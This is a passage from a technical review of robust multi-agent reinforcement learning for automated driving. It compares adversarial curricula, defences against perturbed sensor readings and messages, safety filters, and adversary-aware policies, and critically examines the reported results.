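The simplest curricula keep one kind of disturbance and make it stronger. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle in Noisy Highway Environments* (Lin, Nie and Hou, 2025) does this for automated vehicles joining a multi-lane highway from a ramp. Its algorithm, CA-MAPPO, adds adversarial errors to the vehicles' observations during MAPPO training and gradually increases their intensity. The vehicles completed more than 70% of merges, with average speeds of up to just over 19 m/s, and did significantly better than vehicles trained with standard MAPPO. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training with errors from the effect of increasing them gradually. The study also varies only the strength of the disturbance, not the type of adversary, and the errors represent poor sensors rather than another road user.

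*Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) had already increased two disturbances together in stages, in simple games between moving particles. Its method trains the agents until they succeed, then raises the noise by a fixed step, skipping levels the agents can already handle. When both observations and actions are noisy, it alternates between raising one noise level and the other.

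Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, apply the idea to surrounding traffic. A "teacher" network controls the other cars at intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, while the defender, the "student", learns to cross using a camera and a laser scanner. A number $\lambda$ sets the difficulty in nine steps from 1 to −1. Each car under the teacher's control receives approximately

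$$r_i=(1-K)(1-|\lambda|)\,r_i^{\text{own}}+K\lambda\,r^{\text{student}}, \qquad K=e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where $r_i^{\text{own}}$ rewards the car's own driving, $r^{\text{student}}$ is the defender's reward, and $d$ is the distance between them. At $\lambda=1$ the car gains when the defender does well, at 0 it mostly looks after itself, and at −1 it gains when the defender does badly. A lower limit of 0.1 keeps both $1-|\lambda|$ and the size of $\lambda$ from vanishing. With $\sigma=5$, and taking distances in metres, $K$ is 0.61 at 5 metres but only 0.01 at 15, so distant cars have little incentive to help or attack.

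The defender moves to a harder level when it succeeds in more than 75% of episodes, and to an easier one when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. Between these limits, the learnability score is at least 0.1875, three quarters of its maximum. Training also returns to an easier level with a probability of 30% to prevent forgetting. The teacher and the defender train in turn, and each update to the teacher changes how hard the levels are. An optional recalibration phase therefore tests the defender at every level before its training resumes.

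The next table compares this defender with one trained in CARLA's rule-based traffic. Both drove at three intersections not used in training. Each cell gives the curriculum-trained defender's result first.

| Test traffic | Success | Collision | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 72% / 76% | 21% / 3% | 2.2 / 1.4 |
| Teacher, helpful ($\lambda=1$) | 65% / 43% | 31% / 38% | 1.8 / 0.8 |
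| Teacher, selfish ($\lambda=0$) | 45% / 47% | 53% / 53% | 1.7 / 0.9 |
| Teacher, hostile ($\lambda=-1$) | 40% / 41% | 58% / 59% | 1.6 / 0.8 |

The curriculum did not improve success against hostile traffic, and its defender collided seven times as often in ordinary traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues nevertheless describe its driving in rule-based traffic as safer. They point out that the other defender exploits the test by waiting until every car has left the intersection, while theirs drives faster and interacts with traffic. These differences improve the defender's driving style but do not make it more robust.

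The results also cast doubt on the levels. On the new intersections, the curriculum-trained defender succeeded in 65% of episodes at the easiest level, which would not have been enough to advance to the next one. Its success rates at $\lambda=-0.5$ and $\lambda=-1$ were almost equal, at 39% and 40%, so the last steps of the scale added no difficulty. The scale changes the other cars' objectives, but in effect it makes a single hostile type stronger.

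### Adding new kinds of driver

The earliest of these traffic studies comes closest to adding types. In 2019, Tang, in *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, trained a car for a "zipper" merge, where some cars have to move from the left lane to the right while others move the opposite way. The car controls its acceleration, steering and turn signals, among up to about ten others. Training with PPO had three stages:

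- In stage 1, all the other cars followed fixed rules.
- In stage 2, about 30% followed the rules, 30% used the policy from stage 1, and 40% used the policy in training.
- In stage 3, the shares were 10% for the rules, 20% for the stage 1 policy, 30% for the stage 2 policy and 40% for the policy in training.

Tang also staged the penalties. The penalty for crashing started at 100 points and rose to 500 over the first 1,000 updates. Performance dipped whenever new drivers entered, then recovered.

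After each stage, the policy drove 250 test merges in the current traffic mix and the earlier ones. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets.

| Policy | Rule-based cars only | Half rule-based, half stage 1 policy | Stage 2 mix | Stage 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | 95.2% (3.2%) | – |
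| After stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 95.2% (4.4%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

The results in the second column are the strongest evidence for staged training. The first policy had adapted to rule-based cars, and its collision rate tripled when half of the other cars were copies of itself. Two more stages of training raised the success rate in that traffic from 77.2% to 94.8%.

The paper's headline improvement, from 63% to 98%, is less informative. The 63% is the success rate of rule-based cars among their own kind, while the 98% is the final policy's success rate in traffic where about 40% of the cars also use that policy. Reinforcement learning alone had already reached 94.8% in rule-based traffic. None of the added drivers was hostile, so the study varies driver types but not adversary types.

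### Keeping attacks solvable

A curriculum of attacks needs a way to tell a hard attack from an impossible one. A success rate of zero cannot do this, because it could mean either. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, define a scenario $\phi$ as solvable if at least one policy can drive through it safely:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\pi,\phi)\ge\delta$$

Here $J$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in the scenario and $\delta$ is a minimum for safe driving. Nobody can try every policy, so their system, AlignADV, tries a single expert, a rule-based driver that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. It brakes if it foresees a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if a car is about to hit it from behind and the road ahead is clear. A scenario counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

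The test can err in both directions. The expert steers only to follow its lane, so it may fail where a swerve would have worked. The expert also knows the future, so it may have time to avoid a car that looks harmless until it swerves, while a driver who has to react would not. A scenario can therefore pass the test and still be impossible in practice for a defender facing a hidden adversary.

Mei and colleagues use the test to retrain a generator of adversarial paths. In each recorded traffic scene, the generator proposes 32 paths for one other car, and the expert drives against each. The algorithm pairs a path that the expert survived with one that it did not, and makes the survivable path more likely. The loss has the same form as in ADV-0, but ADV-0 made the path that was worse for the defender more likely. If the expert fails against all 32 paths, the algorithm raises the probability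 of those that let the expert get further.

Retraining reduced unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, raising the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks stayed about as varied and as dangerous, with the average shortest time to collision remaining close to 0.58 seconds. The path counts and percentages match a total of 32 paths for each of the study's 480 scenes, so the check probably included scenes used for retraining.

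Unsolvable paths may affect training even though they made up only 4% of the original paths. Attack methods pick the most dangerous of the 32 candidates for training, and unsolvable paths are probably more common among those.

### Choosing scenes by predicted success

AlignADV also decides which scenes the defender should practise. Success rates change as the defender learns, and measuring them in thousands of scenes would require constant simulation. A separate network therefore predicts them. Its main inputs are:

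- the defender's actions in 149 standard situations, which Mei and colleagues call a *behavioural fingerprint*,
- the actions that the current policy would take in situations that an earlier version encountered in the scene, and
- estimates of how good those actions are, from the defender's own value networks and from those of two trained expert policies.

The predictor was right about success or failure in 73% of cases. Among the tenth of cases where it was most confident of failure, it was right 88.5% of the time. Removing the fingerprint lowered these figures only slightly, to 72.8% and 87.4%.

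Mei and colleagues describe their method as guided by learnability, but they weight scenes by $1-p$, where $p$ is the defender's success rate, rather than by $p(1-p)$. Scenes with success rates of 0.02, 0.50 and 0.95 therefore get weights of 0.98, 0.50 and 0.05, so the defender practises an almost hopeless scene about twice as often as an even one. This would waste much of the training if many scenes were unsolvable, so the method relies on the retrained generator to keep most scenes solvable.

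The share of episodes with a newly generated attack rises from zero to 90% over the first half of training. The predictor updates the weights every 25,000 steps. The experiments used MetaDrive and TD3, with 382 recorded scenes for training, 98 for testing, and 1 million training steps. The baseline was CAT, the earlier attack method from the ADV-0 comparison.

| Attacks in training | Choice of scenes | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic |
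|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| CAT | Random | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Solvable | Random | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Solvable | By fixed complexity and risk | 14.70% | 35.50% |
| Solvable | By past results | 14.85% | 34.97% |
| Solvable | By predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% |

The paper reports that in ordinary traffic, the full method reduced the crash rate from CAT's 15.95% to 11.80%, a relative reduction of 26%, with 59% as many training steps. In adversarial traffic, the relative reduction was 12%.

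The 59% refers to the number of steps needed to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%. CAT finished at 15.95%, so it only just reached that target, near the end of training. For a target of 36% in adversarial traffic, the full method needed 69% of CAT's steps. These counts cover the defender's training but exclude the work of preparing the generator, the predictor and the two expert policies.

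The ablations separate the effects of the method's two parts, solvable attacks and the choice of scenes. In ordinary traffic, solvable attacks account for 1.2 percentage points of the improvement over CAT and the choice of scenes for 3.0. In adversarial traffic, solvable attacks account for 2.5 points and the choice of scenes for 1.9. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. Choosing scenes by fixed difficulty or past results brought no clear benefit over random choice, and in adversarial traffic both did slightly worse. All the alternative ways of choosing scenes were tested with solvable attacks, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing scenes by predicted success would also help with CAT's attacks.

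The study varies scenarios and the frequency of attacks. Its adversary is always a car on a path fixed in advance, so the study does not add adversary types in stages.

### Searching for a training order

*Lamarck's Driving School* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects the mixtures of training scenes that produce the best drivers, without assuming any measure of difficulty. Each of 12 generations has ten candidate policies. Each policy trains for 25,000 steps on its own mixture, and then all ten take the same driving test. The next generation inherits the best candidates' mixtures, with random changes, and what their policies have learned. The title refers to Lamarck because the policies inherit acquired abilities.

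The scenes came from 400 Waymo recordings, with 1,510 variants that broadened the traffic and 658 dangerous variants made with CAT. Ye and colleagues then averaged the successful mixtures into a fixed plan with six stages:

| Training steps | Traffic |
|---|---|
| 0–25,000 | Dense, with short gaps |
| 25,000–75,000 | Smooth and well spaced |
| 75,000–150,000 | Fast, dense and abrupt |
| 150,000–250,000 | Sparse, on roads with more complex edges |
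| 250,000–275,000 | Slow, with wide safety margins |
| 275,000–300,000 | Calm and steady |

The plan does not run from easy to hard. The most demanding interactions come in the middle, and training ends with calm traffic.

Policies trained with this plan scored 82.7 out of 100 on a combined measure, averaged over five runs. Policies trained on recorded traffic scored 78.6, those trained with a conventional three-stage curriculum from easy to hard scored 79.8, and those trained with CAT scored 80.1. On new Waymo scenes, the plan had the lowest collision rate, at 13.2%. On nuScenes, another collection of recorded urban traffic, its collision rate was higher than CAT's (21.9% versus 20.0%), but its overall success was also higher, mainly because its policies left the road less often.

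The search took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as one run of the finished plan, so it is worthwhile only if developers reuse the plan. A version that picked scenes at random scored 71.8, compared with 84.0 for the best policy from the search, but each figure comes from a single run. Neither ablation changed the order of the six stages. The final tests used recorded traffic, so the results show better clean performance but not resistance to an adversary. The study varied the mixture of scenes rather than adversary types.

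### How staged training can fail

None of these traffic studies adds several hostile types one after another. The case for doing so is based on results about adversary strength, ordinary drivers and scenarios, which also indicate where it could go wrong.

Later training can make the defender forget what it learned against earlier types. Tang's policy may have done so between stages 2 and 3, when the share of rule-based cars in training fell from 30% to 10% and the policy's collision rate among such cars rose from 3.6% to 6.0%. Each collision rate comes from 250 test merges, so the difference could be chance. AlignADV partly guards against forgetting by giving a scene more weight again when its predicted success falls. But it keeps only the five most recent attacks for each recorded scene, so it can't replay older ones.

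Replay cannot help if two types require opposite responses, as with drivers who want a crash and drivers who want to hold up traffic. If changing the share of replay only improves success against one type by reducing it against the other, the defender probably has to recognise which type it is facing.

The order in which adversary types are added can matter, because an early adversary shapes which situations the defender experiences later. If a second stage added a car that attacks during overtaking, Doreste and colleagues' overcautious highway defenders would pass that stage without learning anything, because they never overtake. Five types can be added in 120 different orders, which is too many to try. Training with a few different orders, and once with all the types from the start for the same number of steps, would at least show whether the chosen order helps.

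The tests for moving to the next stage cover only the adversary types on the list. Tang's first policy would have passed a 90% threshold in rule-based traffic, but its success rate was 77.2% when half of the cars behaved in a way that was new to it, even though those cars were not trying to cause a crash. Developers can estimate the effect of a missing type by leaving one out of training and testing against it, but only for types they have thought of.

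## Defending against false sensor readings and messages

An adversary can cause a crash by changing what other vehicles perceive or are told, even if it drives perfectly or stays off the road. Colluding cars caused delays by sending false data to traffic signals, but false data sent to a moving car can cause a collision.

### How one wrong metre causes a crash

Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². To stop, it needs

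$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{10^2}{2\times 4}=12.5\text{ m}$$

Its policy starts to brake when the reported gap falls to 13 m. If an attacker adds 1 m to every reading, the car starts to brake when the true gap is 12 m and hits the other vehicle at $\sqrt{10^2-2\times4\times12}=2$ m/s. An error of 5 m would raise the impact speed to 6 m/s.

Studies of such attacks usually let the attacker add an error $\delta$ to the defender's observation and cap each entry of $\delta$ at $\epsilon$. CA-MAPPO trained merging vehicles with similar errors. To find a harmful error, the attacker typically computes how a small change in each input would shift the policy's output, moves every input slightly in the harmful direction, and repeats. This requires access to the defender's network.

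### Making the policy less sensitive

One defence is to penalise a policy for changing its action sharply when its input changes slightly. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, call their version ERNIE. In essence, it adds this penalty to ordinary training:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta),\,\pi(o)\big)$$

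$D$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. For each observation $o$, the algorithm searches for the small error that changes the policy's output most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. Each adjustment accounts for how it will change the error that the search finds, which makes training more stable.

A theorem supports the approach. Suppose that an input error of size $\epsilon$ changes the action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$ in total, and that the reward at each step lies between −1 and 1. Then errors of that size at every step can change the expected return by at most

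$$\frac{2L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The theorem holds even if the traffic changes abruptly, but the bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound equals $20{,}000\,L\epsilon$, while the return cannot vary by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if $L\epsilon$ is below 0.01, meaning the attacker can shift less than half a percentage point of probability from one action to another.

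Smoothness can also worsen driving when nobody is attacking. The car in the braking example should do nothing at 14 m and brake firmly at 13 m, but a smoother policy has to start braking gently much earlier, so it drives more slowly. Bukharin and colleagues prove that smooth policies close to the optimum exist when the environment is smooth, but the closer the policy must be to the optimum, the less smooth it is guaranteed to be. Collisions are abrupt, and the researchers accept that the best policy in an environment with abrupt changes may not be smooth.

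In reported tests on traffic signals and on games between moving particles, ERNIE improved robustness to noisy observations, changed dynamics and malicious agents without losing efficiency. To handle malicious agents, ERNIE adds a second penalty that discourages large changes in the team's estimated value when a few members act differently.

### Misleading the cameras of cooperating cars

In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and Aouf (2025) adapted ERNIE to driving and compared it with their own method, R-CCMARL. Three cars using the same policy cross an intersection in CARLA, one going straight and two turning left. Each car receives a camera image and five numbers, such as its speed and distance from the road centre, and shares features of these observations with the others.

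The attacker alters only the images. It calculates, in 20 small steps and without learning, the change that most strongly pushes the car toward accelerating and steering the wrong way. If it alters one car's image, the features that car shares with the others may mislead them too.

R-CCMARL combines a penalty on changed actions, similar to ERNIE's, with an estimate of collision risk. For two cars whose paths cross, the risk is the time both would be in the crossing zone together, divided by the time from the first arrival to the last departure. If one car would be in the zone from second 2 to second 4 and the other from second 3 to second 5, the risk is 1/3. A network learns to predict future risk, and each car receives credit for how much it adds to or removes from the group's total.

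The table shows how often the cars reached their destinations, averaged over the three cars. Each condition had 50 episodes. "Risk estimate only" is R-CCMARL without training against attacks.

| Intersection | Policy | No attack | One car attacked | All cars attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction, no other traffic | MAPPO | 81% | 43% | 13% |
| T-junction, no other traffic | Risk estimate only | 97% | 71% | 52% |
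| T-junction, no other traffic | R-CCMARL | 98% | 92% | 84% |
| Four-way, seven other cars | ERNIE | 74% | 58% | 24% |
| Four-way, seven other cars | R-CCMARL | 79% | 65% | 52% |

More than half of the improvement over MAPPO under the full attack came from the risk estimate, which involves no adversarial training. A policy that leaves more time between cars has more room for error, whatever the cause. R-CCMARL's advantage over ERNIE is clear only when all the cars are attacked, since 50 episodes are too few to establish a difference of seven percentage points. The comparison also favours R-CCMARL because it trained against the same kind of attack used in the tests.

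The attack also harmed a car whose camera it had not altered. When the attacker altered the third car's image, the second car's success rate under MAPPO fell from 66% to 10%. The false image could have affected the second car through shared information, or the misled third car could have driven into the second car's path. The experiment does not separate these effects.

### Attackers that plan ahead

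Attacks computed one step at a time miss errors that do harm only in combination. One slight acceleration is harmless, but several in a row can bring a car into a junction at the wrong moment. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains an attacker with reinforcement learning. Its method, IGCARL, trains a single car in SUMO to turn left across oncoming traffic. The car observes its own speed and heading and the relative positions and velocities of six neighbours, and controls only its acceleration.

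At each step, the attacker chooses the acceleration it wants from the car, then searches for a bounded error in the observation that will produce it. The attacker earns 1 point for a collision and no other reward. The defending car earns its speed divided by 15 m/s at each step and loses 1 point for a collision. A zero-sum attacker would have a weaker incentive to cause collisions, because holding the car at a standstill for one step instead of letting it drive at 13 m/s would gain the attacker 0.87 points, nearly as much as the collision penalty.

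IGCARL places two constraints on the defender's training:

- When the observation is correct, the attacker's own value network must predict little collision risk from the defender's action. This protects clean performance.
- The defender's action under attack must stay close to the action it would have taken with the correct observation.

The algorithm gives each constraint a weight, which rises while the defender violates the constraint.

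*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same task but limits the attacker to five attacks in an episode of up to 30 steps. The attacker must learn when to attack and what to make the car do. Its inputs include how many attacks it has left and what the car is about to do. With so few attacks, the defender rarely practises against one. The paper's method, CARRL, therefore stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of every training batch from each. It applies the constraint on changed actions only to attacked steps, since including the other steps would weaken its effect.

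The table compares the success rates of IGCARL and CARRL with those of the best rival in each study. The studies used different attackers, so the two methods' figures are not comparable with each other.

| Largest error $\epsilon$ | IGCARL | Best rival | CARRL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 96.0% | 99.2% | – | – |
| 0.03 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 96.3% | 68.0% |
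| 0.05 | 87.2% | 68.2% | 95.6% | 48.2% |
| 0.07 | – | – | 61.3% | 38.7% |

The abstract of the IGCARL paper claims a relative improvement in success rate of at least 27.9%. At $\epsilon=0.05$, IGCARL's success rate was 87.2%, which is 19 percentage points above the 68.2% of the best rival, DARRL, an earlier method that trains against the worst error at each step. The claim does not hold at $\epsilon=0.01$, where IGCARL did slightly worse than DARRL and two other methods. The CARRL paper claims a reduction in collision rate of at least 22.66%, but this figure is in percentage points. At $\epsilon=0.07$, the collision rate fell from 61.33% to 38.67%, a relative reduction of 37%.

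IGCARL's success rate is higher at $\epsilon=0.05$ than at 0.03, which is odd. An attacker allowed errors up to 0.05 can also use any error up to 0.03, so a competent one should harm the same policy at least as much. Either the two levels tested different defender policies, or the stronger attacker had not found its best attacks. In the second case, the 87.2% success rate overstates the defender's robustness.

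Results for the baseline methods also vary between the two studies, although both studies come largely from the same research group. Without an attack, DARRL succeeded in 98.5% of episodes in the IGCARL study and 81.7% in the CARRL study. A new method's apparent gain therefore depends partly on how well the baselines were trained. Neither study compares IGCARL with CARRL under the same attack.

The physical size of these errors is also unclear. The defender in the CARRL study observes vehicles up to 200 m away. If the software scales that range to 1, an error of 0.05 could shift a vehicle's observed position by 10 m, far more than was needed in the braking example.

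Fan and colleagues also provide evidence against relying on smoothness alone. They measured how much each policy's action changed under small input errors at five points in an episode. Among the methods compared with IGCARL, a policy trained with TD3 showed the smallest changes, yet it completed only 5% of turns against the learned attacker at $\epsilon=0.05$. The policy was already weak without an attack, completing 74% of turns, but that explains little of the drop.

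### Robustness bought with speed

CARRL's defender gives up speed for safety. Without an attack, it averages 11.0 m/s, compared with 13.0 m/s for a policy trained with PPO. Driving 15% slower shortens the braking distance by 28%, which would help against many attacks without any special training. The study does not test a normally trained policy limited to 11 m/s, so it is unclear how much of the safety gain comes from the lower speed. IGCARL's defender is only about 4% slower than the PPO policy.

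Wei and colleagues also tested CARRL against an attacker that could act at every step. They report that its collision rate was 26.83% lower and its success rate 6.5% lower than those of a version trained against constant attacks. If both differences are in percentage points, CARRL's car neither crashed nor completed its turn in about 33 more episodes per hundred.

Minimising *regret* is a possible remedy for such caution. Regret is the difference between the return a policy gets and the best return it could have got had it known the true situation. Suppose a car doubts a reported gap and has three options, with these illustrative returns:

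| Action | Gap is as reported | Gap is shorter | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow down | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Stop | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A defender that prepares for the worst case stops, because the worst return from stopping is 5, higher than the worst return from either other action. However, stopping gives up half the possible return whenever the reading is correct. A defender that minimises its largest regret slows down, because the return from slowing down is never more than 1 point below the best available. These choices depend on the scores. If slowing down led to a crash in the shorter gap, and a crash deducted 100 points, both defenders would stop.

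### False messages

Messages are harder to protect than sensor readings because an attacker who controls a transmitter can send anything, while one who tampers with a camera may have to keep the changes small to avoid notice. ERNIE's bound grows in proportion to the error, so it offers no protection against a fabricated message. Likewise, training against errors of up to 0.05 does not prepare a car for a message that reports a vehicle that does not exist.

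In Traffic Junction, a standard test of learned communication, cars with a limited view follow fixed routes through a grid, and at each step they advance one cell or brake. They exchange lists of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. A corrupted message can cause a car to enter an occupied cell even if the car's own sensors work. The receiver can't easily check such a message because no physical law governs its contents. A reported speed is easier to check. If a car cannot brake harder than 6 m/s², its speed cannot fall by more than 0.6 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a larger reported drop must be wrong.

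R-CCMARL initially gives no weight to neighbours' messages and increases the weight as training progresses. This does not protect a car from a neighbour that was reliable in training and later starts sending false messages. Also training the car with missing or replaced messages would at least teach it to cross without them, though probably more slowly. Identifying which neighbour is sending false messages is a separate problem, which arises whenever the adversary is hidden.

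### A last check on every action

All these defences change what the policy learns, and none of them guarantees a safe action. A *control barrier function* instead checks each action before the car carries it out. It assigns every state $x$ a safety margin $h(x)$, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a required clearance. A filter then applies the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

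$$h(x_{k+1})\ge(1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)$$

where $k$ counts time steps and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the margin may shrink. If the margin starts at zero or above and every command meets the condition, the margin never becomes negative.

However, such a command may not exist. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. With $\lambda=0.2$, the condition lets it approach a stationary vehicle at full speed until the margin is down to 7 m. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 16 m to stop, so by then a collision is unavoidable.

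Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solve this problem with a filter that looks further ahead, predicting what would happen if every vehicle carried out the proposed command and then braked to a standstill along its route. The filter applies the barrier condition to the smallest margin along that prediction. Full braking always satisfies this condition, so a safe command always exists as long as the vehicles start from a state in which braking would avoid a collision. Each vehicle broadcasts its state and route once per step and calculates its own command. To keep two vehicles from using the same free space, the filter gives each a share of it.

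The tests used ten deliberately unsafe policies at a roundabout and an intersection, with 60 one-minute runs for each filter. Without a filter, the vehicles had 1.39 collisions per kilometre. Filters that checked only one step ahead reduced this to between 0.25 and 1.22, and the new filter prevented every collision. It also raised the number of vehicles completing their routes from 0.87 to 1.20 per second. In a reconstruction of recorded traffic at a German roundabout, filtered policies replaced all 1,264 human drivers. They had no collisions over 115 km, and the median trip took 14% less time, though the ride was much jerkier.

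None of these tests included false data. A filter can absorb errors of a known size if it keeps extra distance. Suppose the reported gap may be wrong by up to 1 m and the car's measured speed by up to 0.5 m/s. At 50 km/h, the speed error can add 1.2 m to the stopping distance, so the car needs 2.2 m of extra margin behind a stationary vehicle. In general, if the reported state $\hat x$ is within a distance $e$ of the true state and the margin changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

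$$h(\hat x)\ge Me \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(x)\ge 0$$

The buffer must also leave enough room to brake after every new reading, because the error can change from one reading to the next. If an attacker exceeds the bound, for example by adding 3 m to the gap, the filter will let through a command that leads to a crash. Xu and colleagues assume reliable communication without delay and require a clearance of only 10 cm between vehicles, so even a modest position error could invalidate their guarantee. Their proof also assumes that both vehicles in a pair use the same broadcast data, but an attacker could send each vehicle a different version.

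The guarantee also fails if another vehicle does not behave as the filter assumes, even when all the data are correct. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, one behind the other, and the filter assumes that neither can brake harder than 6 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 12 m rather than 16 m, and the car behind hits it if the gap was less than 4 m.

The filtered vehicles at the roundabout save time by relying on this cooperation. They were more likely than not to enter ahead of a circulating vehicle that would arrive in more than 1.4 seconds, whereas human drivers wanted 3.9 seconds. In one case, the circulating vehicle had to slow from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s to let another in. A hostile driver in the circulating vehicle could cause a crash just by keeping a constant speed. A filter that did not assume others would brake would be safer against such a driver, but its vehicles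 would have to wait for larger gaps and would lose some of the time saved.

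## Policies that reason about a possible adversary

A car that waits for larger gaps in case another driver is hostile would lose less time if it did so only when it had a reason to. Deciding when that is takes an *adversary-aware policy*, whose learning or decisions explicitly model an adversary's possible behaviour. The term covers three approaches:

- The policy learns to value each action by what would follow if an adversary responded in the most damaging way.
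- The policy receives the adversary's type as an input and learns a response to each type.
- The policy does not know the type, or whether there is an adversary at all. It acts on probabilities, which it revises as it watches the other agents.

### Yield or proceed

A small example with illustrative numbers shows how these approaches differ. The defender reaches a junction at the same time as another car. Yielding costs 1 point. Proceeding costs nothing if the other driver is ordinary, but if the driver is hostile, there is a 50% chance of a crash that costs 100 points. If the defender believes with probability $b$ that the driver is hostile, the expected costs are

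$$\text{yield: } 1, \qquad \text{proceed: } b\times\tfrac12\times100=50b$$

Proceeding has the lower expected penalty as long as $b$ is below 2%. A worst-case policy always yields because it assumes that the driver is hostile and compares a penalty of 1 for yielding with a penalty of 50 for proceeding.

Suppose a defender meets 10,000 drivers, one per crossing, and 100 of them are hostile. The other car's approach looks suspicious in 600 crossings, and 90 of these involve a hostile driver. The defender then puts the probability that the other driver is hostile at 15% in the suspicious crossings and about 0.1% in the other 9,400. A policy that yields when this probability exceeds 2% therefore yields only in the suspicious crossings.

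| Policy | Expected cost over 10,000 crossings | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields (worst case) | 10,000 | 0 |
| Always proceeds | 5,000 | 50 |
| Yields above a 2% belief | 1,100 | 5 |
| Knows who is hostile | 100 | 0 |

Acting on a belief about the other driver incurs a penalty 89% lower than the worst-case policy's, but it allows five crashes that constant yielding would have prevented. Whether this trade-off is justified depends on the penalty for a crash. At 10,000 points per crash, the threshold for yielding falls to 0.02%. Even the unsuspicious crossings exceed that threshold, so the belief-based policy also yields every time and gets no benefit from telling drivers apart.

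The benefit also depends on the signs remaining informative. If hostile drivers learned to approach like ordinary drivers, the defender would yield to 510 ordinary drivers and proceed in front of all 100 hostile ones. The total penalty would be 5,510, more than if it had ignored the signs and always proceeded.

### Valuing actions by the worst response

The ordinary equation for action values assumes that the defender's next action will take effect as chosen. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, assume instead that an adversary will add an error $\delta$ to it, of size at most $\epsilon$, and will choose the error that lowers the return most:

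$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\big]\Big]$$

The value on the right accounts for the worst error at each later step, so $Q_{\text{adv}}$ reflects the damage from a planned series of errors.

The method, *optimal adversary-aware policy iteration*, repeats two steps:

1. Update $Q_{\text{adv}}$ for the current policy with the equation above.
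2. Change the policy to maximise $\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta)$, the value of its action after the worst error.

Suppose that accelerating at 2 m/s² takes a car through a gap and is worth 10 points, while accelerating at less than 1.9 m/s² causes a crash and is worth −100. Braking is worth 7 points, even with small errors. An ordinary policy accelerates. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the worst value of accelerating is −100, so the adversary-aware policy brakes.

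Nie and colleagues prove that, with exact calculations, the values converge to the policy's return against its optimal adversary, no update makes the policy worse against that adversary, and the loop ends at the best policy. The method doesn't train an adversary, whereas alternating training needs a new one in every round. The practical versions, built on PPO and TD3, are approximate because neural networks estimate the values and a few gradient steps search for the worst error. They also keep an ordinary value estimate and give it 40% to 60% of the weight, to protect clean performance. When the two estimates pull the policy in opposite directions, the TD3 version removes from each adjustment the part that works against the other. Without this correction, results were worse in every test.

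The tests used simulated robots rather than vehicles, and each method was trained at least ten times. The table gives average rewards, first for the ordinary algorithm and then for the adversary-aware version.

| Robot and algorithm | No attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 2,964 / 3,135 | −114 / 523 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,324 / 4,705 | 1,319 / 1,936 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 / 3,413 | 1,473 / 2,575 |
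| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 / 6,228 | 719 / 2,853 |
| Half-Cheetah, TD3 | 9,745 / 12,088 | 2,941 / 3,228 |

The method improved performance both with and without an attack, which is unusual. Nie and colleagues tuned the weighting and the error size for each task, so part of the gain may come from tuning. Robustness was still limited, as the adversary-aware Half-Cheetah lost 73% of its reward under the strongest attack. That attack picked its errors using the same equation as the defence, and an adversary that learned by other means might find more damaging ones.

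Methods that trained a robot alongside an adversary did far worse on some tasks, scoring only 1,461 points on Half-Cheetah without an attack. Song saw much smaller losses with this kind of adversary, so the size of the loss may depend on the task and setup.

In these tests, the adversary distorts the defender's own actions, as in Ma and colleagues' work on steering errors. Other road users do harm through actions of their own. An earlier algorithm, M3DDPG, covers that case. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, built it on MADDPG, a method in which each agent's value network sees the actions of all agents during training. For agent $i$, the new equation is

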